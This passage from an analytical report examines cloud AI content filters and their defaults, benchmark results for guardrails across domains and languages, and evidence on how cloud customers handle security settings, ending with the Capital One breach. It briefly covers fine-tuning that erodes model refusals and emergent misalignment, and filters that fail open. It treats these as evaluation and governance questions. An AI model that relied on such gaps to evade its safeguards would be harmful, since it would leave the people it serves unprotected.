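Besides the cloud companies' own filters, customers can use several free tools. Llama Guard is Meta's family of downloadable classifiers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also downloadable, applies a policy that the customer writes. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for connecting checks like these to an application, so its accuracy depends largely on which checks the customer connects.

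| Tool | Who runs it | On by default? | Who may weaken it or switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's filters for OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Yes, at medium severity | Customers may adjust it; switching it off needs Microsoft's approval |
| Azure's filters for serverless catalogue models (older portal) | Microsoft | Yes, at medium severity for text | Customer |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon | No | Customer |
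| Google's safety settings for Gemini | Google | No, since Gemini 2.5 | Customer, apart from a few fixed filters |
| Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, NeMo Guardrails | Whoever installs them | No | Whoever installs them |

None of the three cloud companies lists a separate default for fine-tuned models. Microsoft applies its default policies to all Azure OpenAI models except Whisper, which transcribes speech, so fine-tuned versions should have them too. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* let any customer loosen the filters until they blocked only high-severity content, but customers needed approval to turn them off, and they still do. Catalogue models are easier to run without filtering. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a switch that turns filtering off for a single endpoint, and warns that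 filtering doesn't run if the customer calls the model through a different programming interface.

On Bedrock, customers create a guardrail and then specify it in their requests to the model, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Customers who do neither have only the model's own refusals and Amazon's abuse detection.

Google says it leaves its adjustable filters off because of "the model's inherent safety". That is a reasonable justification for Gemini as Google trained it, but a much weaker one for a version that a customer has fine-tuned. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* also lists fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information, which remain on whatever the customer does.

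Google's settings also make it harder for customers to measure a problem. The default setting, "off", gives the customer no scores. "Block none" returns scores without blocking anything, so a customer could use it to see whether a tuned model's answers were getting worse. But Google restricts that setting and lets anyone use "off". For models, Azure has a more helpful option that labels harmful text and lets the customer decide what to do.

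Even a filter that is on by default can fail to run. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* the customer has to check the response for an error message to find out. An agent's guardrail also completely replaces the guardrail of the model underneath it, so a team that builds an agent on a carefully filtered model can loosen the filter without changing the model's settings. Microsoft also describes the "low" threshold as the least restrictive, when it is the most restrictive because it blocks everything from low severity upwards. A customer that trusted this description would choose the opposite of what it wanted.

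Little is known about how many organisations use guardrails. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* cites research by AWS and the consultancy Accenture, in which organisations that communicated a mature approach to responsible AI saw an 82 per cent improvement in employees' trust in adopting AI. That finding doesn't show how many organisations use guardrails. It also benefits both companies, since AWS sells guardrails and Accenture sells advice about AI. None of the vendors' documents discussed here gives the share of customers with a guardrail switched on, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google could presumably count them. Bedrock's logging is off by default, so many customers may have no record of their own to check.

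### Tests in medicine, finance and law

The most important measures in a guardrail test are the detection rate, which is the share of harmful texts the guardrail catches, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts it blocks. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both with 1,100 harmful medical requests, on subjects such as poisoning and overdose, and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam.

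| Guardrail | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 1,085 of 1,100 (98.6%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B), from IBM | 1,063 (96.6%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| ShieldGemma (2B), from Google | 1,044 (94.9%) | 53 (5.3%) |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 506 (46.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The percentages for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma follow from the counts, because the paper's own percentages for those two are slightly too high.

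In the same study, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of the harmful requests, while UltraMedical, a fine-tuned medical model of the same family and size, did so for 61.2 per cent. If Llama Guard had screened the requests first, only 15 would have reached UltraMedical, so it could not have given unsafe answers to more than 1.4 per cent of all the harmful requests. OpenAI's tool would have let through 594, more than half.

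Llama Guard cut the original model's unsafe answers from 1.6 to 0.1 per cent, but the model's score for safe helpfulness fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. That score rewards answers that withhold dangerous details and still offer useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor. The model had been handling most of these requests well, but the guardrail replaced its answers with a bare refusal. Someone asking about an overdose would then get no referral to a doctor, though they may especially need one.

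Amazon's guardrails look weaker in independent tests than in its marketing. Amazon says on its AWS page *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* that they block "up to 88% of harmful content". It doesn't name the test data or give a false-alarm rate, and "up to" may mean that only the best category reached 88 per cent. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on AI-written examples based on more than 150 real policies, from social media rules to guidance for lawyers. The table gives detection rates for four of them.

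| Detection rate, per cent | Messaging | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's filters | 12.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 27.9 | 53.0 | 33.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 75.9 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 90.0 |

Bedrock's best result in any part of the test was 79.7 per cent, in cybersecurity, and its worst was 27.1 per cent, on examples based on the EU AI Act. Azure scored near zero mostly because its four categories don't cover subjects such as insider trading or forged evidence. Its scores are therefore a poor measure of how well its filters do the job they were designed for, but they do suggest that a bank shouldn't rely on those filters to catch financial misconduct. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company with an interest in showing that existing tools leave gaps. *ExpGuard* (2026),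 which introduces a guardrail specially trained for finance, healthcare and law, also reports that general tools often fall short in those fields.

A newer version of a guardrail isn't always better for a particular customer. On legal examples, Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6 per cent of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 4 only 65.8 per cent, although the newer version did better on social media. A customer that updates its filter therefore needs to test it again. The same applies to Google's customers when they change models, because Google keeps the configurable filter fixed for each released model but may change it for the next.

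The filters also differ in speed. Kumar and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.068 seconds for Azure's filters, 0.197 for Bedrock's and 1.54 for Llama Guard. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing guardrail, and the delay of a downloadable model like Llama Guard depends heavily on the hardware. Still, waiting a second and a half for an answer to begin would annoy people using a chatbot. Customers can shorten the wait by streaming the answer while the filter checks it, but the end user may then read part of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

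### Languages other than English

Microsoft has trained and tested its four main text filters in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the filters can work in many other languages but that quality may vary, and tells customers to do their own testing.

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 13 guardrails at their default settings by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The researchers wrote or collected 1,341 examples in Singlish, the English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate (d) with precision (p), the share of a filter's blocks that are correct: F1 = 2pd ÷ (p + d).

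| F1 score, out of 100 | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

Azure's filters averaged 66.2 across the four languages, and Model Armor, a separate Google product, averaged 69.5. Bedrock's scores in Chinese and Tamil are so low that the default version probably didn't support those languages. A customer serving Tamil speakers could turn on the guardrail, see almost no blocks and conclude that its end users were sending few harmful requests.

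The high scores are less impressive than they look because 76.6 per cent of the examples were unsafe. A filter that blocked everything would have a detection rate of 100 per cent and a precision of 76.6 per cent. Its F1 score would be 86.7, higher than every guardrail's average, including gpt-oss-safeguard's 81.7. The test is therefore good at showing which tools miss harmful text, but not which ones wrongly block harmless text. Chua and colleagues also found some of their examples by searching for mistakes made by four of the 13 tools, including Azure's and Bedrock's, which puts those four at a disadvantage.

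*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gaps between languages. It scored each tool across all possible thresholds, so a badly chosen default didn't count against the tool. On general requests, Azure's score fell from 80.0 in English to 74.5 in seven Southeast Asian languages, and Llama Guard 4's fell from 92.6 to 84.6. The choice of threshold mattered a good deal. Two of the downloadable classifiers did best at a threshold of about 0.1, whereas Chua and colleagues had used 0.5 for tools that report probabilities because most customers would use that value.

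Translation alone wouldn't fix the problem. When the requests involved local taboos and customs, scores dropped by about 36 points even in English.

Tasawong and colleagues found that when a harmless request received a harmful answer, Llama Guard 3 (8B) misjudged the pair more than 99 per cent of the time, often marking both as safe. Fine-tuning can lead to such pairs by causing emergent misalignment. A filter on requests can't help in these cases because the requests are harmless, and this filter on answers mostly didn't help either.

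### What a filter does to a million requests

A test set in which half or three quarters of the examples are harmful makes a filter's blocks look far more accurate than they would be in a real product, where nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a customer's product receives a million requests, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1,000, are harmful. Assume the filter catches 88 per cent of the harmful requests, the most that Amazon's figure allows, and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the harmless ones, a rate chosen for illustration. It would then block 880 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so only about 4 per cent of its blocks would be correct.

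The filter stops 880 harmful requests and misses 120. It also blocks 2 per cent of 999,000 harmless requests, which is 19,980. Only 880 of its 20,860 blocks are correct, or about 4 per cent. In general, if h is the harmful share of requests, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of blocks that are correct = h × d ÷ [h × d + (1 − h) × f].

The other rows of the table use the rates that Li and colleagues measured, as if the product were a medical assistant.

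| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 88%, wrongly blocks 2% | 880 | 120 | 19,980 | 4.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 986 | 14 | 73,926 | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 966 | 34 | 37,962 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 460 | 540 | 1,998 | 18.7% |

A filter that catches 88 per cent of harmful requests would have to block fewer than one in 1,100 harmless requests for half of its blocks to be correct. The assumed false-alarm rate of 2 per cent may be too low. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of a new guardrail blocked between 3.7 and 5.1 per cent of harmless text requests in real traffic, and that both versions of a competitor, Qwen3Guard, blocked more. At those rates, only about 2 per cent of blocks would be correct. But on traffic that included images, the same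 guardrail blocked no more than 0.6 per cent of harmless requests, so a customer can't safely assume that a false-alarm rate measured on someone else's product will apply to its own.

A filter can be worth using even if few of its blocks are correct, since a harmful answer can do far more damage than a wrongly blocked question. But its benefit depends only on the harmful requests that the model would have answered without it. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 5.5 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning on Alpaca and 31.8 per cent afterwards. If the filter catches 88 per cent of the harmful requests that the model would answer, it prevents about 48 harmful answers per million requests with the original model and about 280 with the fine-tuned one. It wrongly blocks 19,980 requests per million in both cases. The filter is worth having on the original model if a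 harmful answer is at least 413 times as bad as a wrong block, and on the fine-tuned model if it is at least 71 times as bad.

This is a good argument for treating fine-tuned models differently. Google's default of "off" may suit an unmodified Gemini but not a tuned one. A platform that has already tested the tuned model could use the result to set the default threshold, making it stricter for models whose refusal rates fell further.

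It is a weaker argument for making the strictest setting the default everywhere. If false alarms rise faster than detections, each further tightening prevents fewer harmful answers for every harmless request it blocks. Customers who get too many complaints will loosen the filter or, where they can, switch it off, and the strict default then no longer protects their users. Reviewing blocks by hand also takes time. At one minute each, 20,860 blocks would take about 350 hours.

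### Customers whose ordinary work looks harmful

Some customers work daily with text that a general filter would treat as dangerous. AWS concedes in *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate business need. Its examples are police analysts reading threats, healthcare providers processing crisis intervention notes, and platforms that moderate users' reports.

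At the rate Li and colleagues measured, Llama Guard would block about one in 14 of a medical customer's harmless clinical questions. One of the questions it blocked was about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients and how to monitor them safely. Doctors need answers to questions like that quickly, so a hospital might choose a more permissive filter and rely more on the model's own refusals and on controlling who can use the product. That makes testing the fine-tuned model more important for the hospital than for most customers.

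Legal customers have almost the opposite problem, because Bedrock's guardrails missed two thirds of the harmful examples in law and Azure's missed nearly all of them. Turning on the default filter would therefore give a law firm little protection against forged evidence or fraudulent filings. The firm would have to add its own rules, since only the customer knows which topics to block. Bedrock lets customers describe these topics, and Amazon's example is a bank that blocks requests for illegal investment advice.

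The base-rate calculation is not a useful guide for content moderation. If half the messages a moderation product reads are violent, most of the filter's blocks will be correct, but the product still won't work because it has to read those messages. Such a customer needs an exemption, which can be limited to incoming messages. Azure applies its controls to requests and answers separately, so Microsoft could approve that exemption and keep the filter on the model's answers, since a classifier like Ayala's should rarely need to write anything violent.

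AWS advises customers with sensitive material to check that the model provider's policy permits their use, then to test models on data similar to their own. It suggests recording how often the model completes the task, which subjects trigger refusals, and whether small changes in wording alter the outcome. Customers could use the same records to choose a guardrail's threshold, provided their sample includes enough ordinary requests to measure false alarms. The sample would need a few thousand ordinary requests to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent with any confidence.

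## Measurements and surveys of what cloud customers do with their settings

There is little data on how many customers test their fine-tuned models, but plenty on how cloud customers set up storage and logins. The cloud data shows how well customers carry out the duties the cloud industry gives them, and how much changes when a provider alters a default.

### Counting open storage buckets from outside

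Every bucket on Amazon's S3 storage service has a web address that contains its name. Anyone who guesses the name can send a request, and the reply shows whether the bucket exists and whether strangers may list its files.

*There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) reports the first large academic scan of cloud storage buckets. The researchers generated millions of candidate names from dictionary words and short letter combinations, and collected more from popular websites and internet traffic records. They found 240,461 real buckets. Anyone could list the files in 14.2 per cent of them, read at least some files in 11.4 per cent, and add files to 2.7 per cent. To test whether they could add files without doing damage, the researchers tried to upload a small text file that told the owner about the problem.

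A bucket may be public on purpose, since many hold images for websites. But 249 of the readable buckets contained database dumps, and 84 contained a type of file that often holds encryption keys. Amazon had made new buckets private by default from the start, so somebody had opened each one, knowingly or not.

In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) showed that earlier scanners mostly found storage buckets with very short names. They used methods from password cracking to guess longer names, and found 2.1 million buckets on Amazon, Google and Alibaba. By their counts, about 8 per cent were public, though the paper gives a higher percentage. Of the public buckets, 10.6 per cent (a little under 1 per cent of all the buckets found) held files whose names suggested sensitive contents, such as private keys or backups.

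Outside scans give much higher figures than the security company Datadog gets by looking inside its customers' accounts.

| Who counted | Buckets examined | Share that were public |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, 2013 | 12,328 on Amazon | 15.8% |
| Continella and colleagues, 2018 | 240,461 on Amazon | 14.2% |
| Cable and colleagues, 2021 | 2.1 million on three clouds | About 8% |
| Datadog, 2022 | Its customers' buckets on Amazon | 2% |
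| Datadog, 2024 | Its customers' buckets on Amazon | 1.48% |

The Rapid7 figure is calculated from the counts in ITPro's *AWS S3 problems*, and the 2022 figure comes from Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022). The fall from 15.8 to 1.48 per cent is mostly due to a change in who was counting. Scanners find buckets that people have linked to or given guessable names, while Datadog also sees forgotten and obscure ones. Datadog's customers also pay for monitoring, so they are probably more careful than average. Datadog acknowledges this bias but considers its sample representative because its customers are varied.

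The results also depend on whether a survey counts buckets or organisations. In 2022, 2 per cent of the buckets were public, but 36 per cent of the organisations that used S3 had at least one public bucket. A company can leak its customers' records even if it has set nearly all of its hundreds of buckets correctly.

### What warnings achieve

Cable and colleagues also measured how quickly anyone notices an open bucket. In October 2020, they set up 35 exposed buckets on each of the three clouds. Strangers began sending requests within 24 hours. Amazon sent a warning after four months, but Google and Alibaba sent none during the study.

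The researchers found that other people had also left warnings for owners, with 7,475 messages in 4,769 public buckets, nearly all on Amazon, saying that anyone could write to the bucket. In 46 per cent of cases the owner kept uploading files, sometimes for years, apparently without noticing the warning.

Recent warnings helped a little. Buckets that received one in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to be closed or deleted within a month as comparable buckets that had not. Buckets with older warnings were less likely to be closed than those with none. Cable and colleagues conclude that warnings work only in the short term, but owners who responded promptly to the older warnings had already dropped out of the sample, leaving those who ignore messages.

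The researchers blame Amazon's higher rate of faulty permissions on the complexity of its permission system. Amazon offered more than 100 separate permissions, compared with 14 at Google and three simple states at Alibaba. This explanation is plausible for Amazon and Google but fits Alibaba badly. Among public buckets whose permissions the researchers could read, strangers could write to 57 per cent at Alibaba and 13 per cent at Amazon. The Alibaba figure is based on only 123 buckets.

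### Four changes of default

When a provider changes a default, researchers get a rough natural experiment. They can compare customers' settings before and after a change the customers didn't choose. The table shows four such changes. The storage and virtual machine figures come from Datadog's customers, and the login figures come from Microsoft or reports of its statements.

| Change | Measure | Earlier | Later | Did it cover existing resources? |
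|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon blocks public access to new buckets, April 2023 | Buckets that are public | 2% (2022) | 1.5% (2023), 1.48% (2024) | No |
| Microsoft blocks public access in new Azure storage accounts, November 2023 | Storage containers that are public | 5% (2023) | 2.6% (2024) | No |
| Amazon makes its stricter metadata service the default in some cases, from 2023 | Virtual machines that enforce it | 7% (2022) | 21% (2023), 32% (2024), about half (2025) | No |
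| Microsoft switches on security defaults for logins, October 2019 | Use of multi-factor login | About 9% (January 2020) | Over 37% (November 2023) | Not until 2022 |

None of the providers randomly assigned customers to the new default, and other things changed at the same time, including customers' awareness of the risks. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of what happened after each change than of what the change caused.

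### Public access to storage

New buckets were already private by default when Amazon added a second protection in April 2023. Since 2018, customers had been able to turn on Block Public Access, which overrides any rule that would make a bucket public. Amazon now began turning it on for every new bucket. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, this was already the default for customers who created buckets by hand on Amazon's website, so the change mainly affected buckets created by software. Customers who want a public bucket can still remove the block after creating it. Existing buckets kept their settings, as AWS (2022) had announced.

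Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reports that the block covered 79 per cent of its customers' buckets, up from 73 per cent a year earlier, but the share of buckets that were public stayed almost the same. Both years' figures date from after the change, so they can't show its immediate effect. The only earlier figure, the rounded 2 per cent from 2022, came from a smaller group of customers.

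The rise in coverage doesn't require any customer to have changed an old bucket. If every new bucket had the block and every old one stayed as it was, the uncovered share would fall from 27 to 21 per cent once the total number of buckets had grown by

27 ÷ 21 − 1 = 29 per cent.

That is believable for a year's growth in cloud storage. It would also explain why exposure hardly fell, because the buckets most likely to be open by mistake were the old ones. Other buckets are open on purpose and will stay open under any default. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that adoption of such blocks was levelling off by 2025.

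Azure's figures look far better. The public share of its storage containers (its equivalent of buckets) fell from 5 to 2.6 per cent in about a year, which Datadog attributes mostly to the new default. But if all the open containers had stayed open and every new one was closed, the total would have had to grow by 92 per cent to produce that drop. Customers probably also closed some old containers, or the mix of customers in Datadog's sample changed.

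### The instance metadata service

The clearest evidence about defaults comes from a more obscure setting. A virtual machine on Amazon's cloud can request facts about itself, including temporary credentials for the customer's account, from a service at a fixed internal address. The original version of this service required only one simple request, so an attacker who could make a web application fetch an address of the attacker's choosing could steal the credentials. The second version, IMDSv2, requires the software to open a session first, which blocks most such attacks.

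Amazon released IMDSv2 in November 2019 and left the old version running alongside it unless customers turned it off. Almost three years later, 93 per cent of the virtual machines in Datadog's sample still accepted the old version, and 95 per cent of the organisations had at least one such machine.

Amazon then changed the default in stages, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023). In March 2023, it released a version of its Linux operating system that used only IMDSv2 by default. In November, it made the same change for machines launched through the quick-start menu on its website. It planned to extend the default to newly released types of machine from mid-2024. Before then, AWS (2024) announced an account setting that makes IMDSv2 the default for all new machines, but customers have to find it and turn it on in each region.

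Enforcement of IMDSv2 tripled in the first year of these changes, from 7 to 21 per cent, according to Datadog (2023). In Datadog's 2024 figures, 42 per cent of machines launched in the two weeks before the data was collected enforced it, compared with 10 per cent of those more than a year old. Part of that gap may exist because organisations that replace their machines often are also better at security. Even so, most of the old machines had plainly kept the setting they started with.

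The effort of switching explains little of the delay. In Datadog's logs, 70 per cent of the machines had used only the new version in the previous two weeks. Their owners could probably have turned off the old version, which had a known security hole, without breaking anything, but only 32 per cent of machines enforced the new one.

The average organisation enforced IMDSv2 on 47 per cent of its machines, but only 32 per cent of all machines had it enforced. The overall figure is lower because organisations with many machines tended to enforce it on a smaller share of them.

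### Multi-factor login

Persuasion alone did little to get Microsoft's business customers to use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. When Microsoft first offered MFA to all its business customers, fewer than 2 per cent of monthly active users adopted it (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020), who ran identity security at Microsoft, wrote that the company had tried marketing and "shouting from the rooftops". By the most optimistic measurement, he reported, about 9 per cent of organisational users ever encountered MFA.

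In October 2019, Microsoft began switching on a package called security defaults for new customer organisations. It required every user to register for multi-factor authentication and blocked older login methods that can't support it. By January 2020, more than 60,000 new organisations had the package and only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use Microsoft's more advanced controls.

For more than two years, Microsoft left organisations that had signed up before October 2019 out of its security defaults. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) announced that Microsoft would now include them, starting with those that had never changed their security settings and didn't use the old login methods. Administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it. Microsoft expected the change to protect another 60 million accounts.

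According to Weinert, the 30 million organisations that already had security defaults suffered 80 per cent less compromise than Microsoft's customers as a whole. Weinert doesn't say whether the figure counts compromised accounts or compromised organisations. The comparison may overstate the effect of the defaults, because organisations that had joined since 2019 may have been smaller and less attractive to attackers than older ones. But the comparison group includes the protected organisations, which makes the gap smaller than it would be against unprotected ones alone.

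Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Pushes MFA Adoption Via Conditional Policies* (2023) reports that MFA use had passed 37 per cent by November 2023. Use began to grow when Microsoft changed the default for new customers, and grew again after another change in 2022. More than half of users still did not use MFA four years after the first change. Microsoft then began rolling out login policies that it selects for each customer based on risk signals, licence and usage.

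The same autumn, Datadog found that only 20.7 per cent of the Microsoft cloud users in its sample who logged in did so without MFA. The two companies measured slightly different things, but the wide gap suggests that a security vendor's customers can be unrepresentative of other cloud customers.

### Settings on AI services

Almost all the figures for AI services come from companies that sell cloud security products and scan their own customers' accounts. These companies benefit when insecure settings look like a serious problem, and they choose which settings to report. Their customers have bought a tool that flags insecure settings, so other cloud customers may be doing worse.

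Amazon's SageMaker offers hosted notebooks, workspaces where developers write and run the code that trains a model. By default, notebook users have root access, which gives them full administrator rights on the underlying machine. Orca Security's *2024 State of AI Security Report* found that 98 per cent of organisations using SageMaker had not disabled root access. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* found that about 91 per cent of organisations using SageMaker had it enabled in at least one notebook. Some developers need those rights to install software, but it is hard to believe that nearly every organisation kept the default deliberately.

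Tenable also looked at the buckets that hold training data for Amazon Bedrock. About 14 per cent of the organisations using Bedrock had at least one such bucket without a full block on public access, and 5 per cent had at least one with overly broad permissions. A bucket without the block can still be private, as most such buckets in Datadog's sample were. But a training bucket matters more than most, because write access lets someone change what the next model learns, and read access may expose customers' conversations.

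Both findings about notebooks count organisations, and Tenable's explicitly includes any organisation with at least one faulty notebook. The share of organisations affected can be many times higher than the share of individual resources at fault, as the bucket figures from 2022 show.

The most recent evidence concerns access keys. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that more than one in five organisations now run AI models through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud services. Customers can connect with either a short-lived credential that the cloud issues automatically or a long-lived key that works until someone cancels it. Thieves value long-lived keys because they can use them to resell access to the models.

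| Service | Finding on long-lived keys, 2026 | Created by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Foundry | 97% of organisations leave them available | Yes |
| Google's Gemini | Nearly half of organisations use them | — |
| Amazon Bedrock | 17% of organisations use them | — |

The Azure figure in the table counts keys that exist, while the others count keys in use. Some Azure customers may never use theirs, so the table does not compare the three defaults on equal terms. The 97 per cent figure still shows that customers leave an unsafe default in place about as readily as Microsoft's new customers kept a safe one.

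Old settings also accumulate in the cloud. The share of Amazon cloud users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20 per cent in 2023 to 30 per cent in 2026, even though Datadog and others warned about such keys throughout that period.

### The forecast that 99 per cent of failures would be the customer's fault

Cloud companies and security vendors often repeat that 99 per cent of cloud security failures are the customer's fault. The figure is a forecast from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Its October 2019 article *Is the Cloud Secure?* predicted that through 2025 at least 99 per cent of these failures would be the customer's fault. Four years earlier, Gartner had predicted 95 per cent through 2020.

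Both figures are forecasts, not measurements. Gartner offers such forecasts to its clients as planning assumptions. The article includes no sample of failures and no test for deciding who was at fault, so nobody can say whether the prediction came true, even though the forecast period is over.

The claim also depends a good deal on how the cloud industry divides duties. If that division assigns every setting to the customer, then every wrong setting is the customer's fault by definition, even when the menu is confusing or the default is unsafe. ITPro took the same view of Rapid7's findings years before Gartner's forecast, blaming users rather than Amazon in its headline.

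Finding that customers are at fault doesn't settle who can prevent the next failure with the least effort, as the case of IMDSv2 shows. In 2022, 93 per cent of virtual machines still accepted the weaker service that IMDSv2 was meant to replace, and the industry's division of duties made customers responsible for them. Yet Amazon was able to change far more of these machines by altering a few launch menus than customers had changed in three years of being told to.

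Counts of how attacks begin are more informative, but they don't show who was at fault either. Datadog cites a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5 per cent of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 started with a software vulnerability. Whether the customer is responsible for such an incident depends on who ran the software and whether a fix was available.

### What customers and developers think their duties are

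Customers may neglect a duty because they don't know it is theirs. The *Oracle and KPMG Cloud Threat Report 2020* surveyed 750 security and IT professionals. Only 8 per cent of IT security executives said they fully understood the shared responsibility model, even though they were specialists and the model had been in use for years. The figure reflects how well people thought they understood the model, though, and a cautious expert might not claim to fully understand something that varies between dozens of services. Oracle sells cloud services and KPMG sells advice about them, so both gain from customers' doubts.

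A better survey would describe a failure, such as a deleted file or an unpatched server, and ask who was responsible for preventing it. For fine-tuning, it could ask who must check that a model still refuses harmful requests after training. The industry's own frameworks contradict each other on this, which suggests that even well-informed respondents would disagree.

Interviews help explain how the confusion arises. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), Widder and Nafus asked 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects about the questions in published guidelines for responsible AI, such as what harm a system might do. The engineers often considered these questions beyond their power, skills or job. Many placed the responsibility with whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

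Modularity is the practice of building software from parts that others can use without knowing how they work. It is efficient because an engineer can improve one component and ignore the rest, but Widder and Nafus argue that it also makes ignoring what happens to the component later seem natural. The developer of a general model can say that harm depends on how the model is used, while a product developer can say that the model came from elsewhere.

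Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common this attitude is, and the engineers weren't selected for their experience fine-tuning models on hosted services. But the pattern fits fine-tuning uncomfortably well, because the provider, the platform and the customer all shape the same model.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

Customers who fine-tune AI models very probably also tend to leave settings alone. Cloud customers showed this tendency with storage, virtual machines, logins and AI keys, in both small and large organisations, and whether the defaults were safe or unsafe. There is no obvious reason to expect a customer that never changed its login settings to seek out an optional safety evaluation.

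Low opt-out rates are less certain to carry over to safety tests on fine-tuned models. Microsoft's customers kept multi-factor authentication partly because it rarely stops anyone from doing legitimate work. When Microsoft extended it to older customers, it began with those whose software would not break. A safety test can block a harmless model, and customers of OpenAI and Microsoft have complained about this. A platform could copy Microsoft's approach by first running the test silently on every fine-tuning job, then making it binding for the kinds of job that almost always pass.

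Old resources should be a smaller problem for fine-tuned models than for cloud storage. A storage bucket can keep its original settings for ten years, but a fine-tuned model on a hosted service usually stops working when the provider retires its base model. If a platform began testing every new fine-tuning job today, the untested models would disappear within a few years as customers retrained them. Open-weight models on customers' own machines would remain a problem because they can run indefinitely.

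The greatest difference is that a working scanner will always report a storage bucket's setting correctly, whereas a safety test can fail a safe model or pass an unsafe one.

This also makes it harder to measure how common the problem is. Suppose that 5 per cent of a platform's fine-tuned models are unsafe, and that its test catches 80 per cent of those but also fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. The share of models that fail will be

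0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.5 per cent,

nearly three times the true figure. A platform that knew both error rates could correct for them:

true share = (share that fail − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10).

But the correction magnifies the effect of chance. With this test, the platform would need a random sample of about 2,300 models to estimate a true share of 5 per cent to within 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, compared with about 460 if the test were perfect.

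Only the platforms could run such a study. Continella and Cable could scan Amazon's buckets from outside because each bucket has a public address. A fine-tuned model usually sits behind a customer's product, where an outsider can't tell that it was fine-tuned or compare it with its base model. The platform has both models and could test a random sample of these pairs without naming any customer. It could also learn more about defaults than Amazon or Microsoft did by turning on a new protection for a random half of new fine-tuning jobs and comparing how often the two groups' models give harmful responses.

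## Case reports of failures where provider and customer shared control

Surveys of cloud settings only count the customers who leave a protection off, while case reports describe what happens when one of those customers loses its data. In the seven cases below, regulators, courts, researchers and journalists recorded what the provider had set, what the customer had done and whom others blamed. Most of the cases also show what the provider changed afterwards. They are therefore good evidence of how duties are divided when two parties control one system.

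Case reports are poor evidence of how often failures happen under shared control, because a failure becomes public only if someone notices it and has a reason to report it. They are also prone to hindsight bias, since the one precaution that would have stopped a particular attack looks obvious after the attack has happened.

### Capital One and Amazon, 2019

In July 2019, the American bank Capital One announced that a hacker had stolen personal information about some 98 million Americans from servers it rented from Amazon. The hacker also took data on 6 million Canadians, according to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*. Prosecutors charged Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, with breaking into the servers of Capital One and about 30 other companies.

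The theft depended on a mistake by the customer and a weakness in the provider's design. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, which allowed an outsider's request to reach a machine behind it. The original version of Amazon's metadata service then issued temporary credentials because it had no way to detect that the request came from an outsider.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had begun moving to the cloud in about 2015 without an effective way of assessing the risks. Internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and the board failed to hold managers to account for some of the problems the auditors did raise. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings, and the order makes none about Amazon. Because the findings concern years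 of management rather than a single firewall, a bank can't expect to satisfy the OCC by citing its cloud provider's security.

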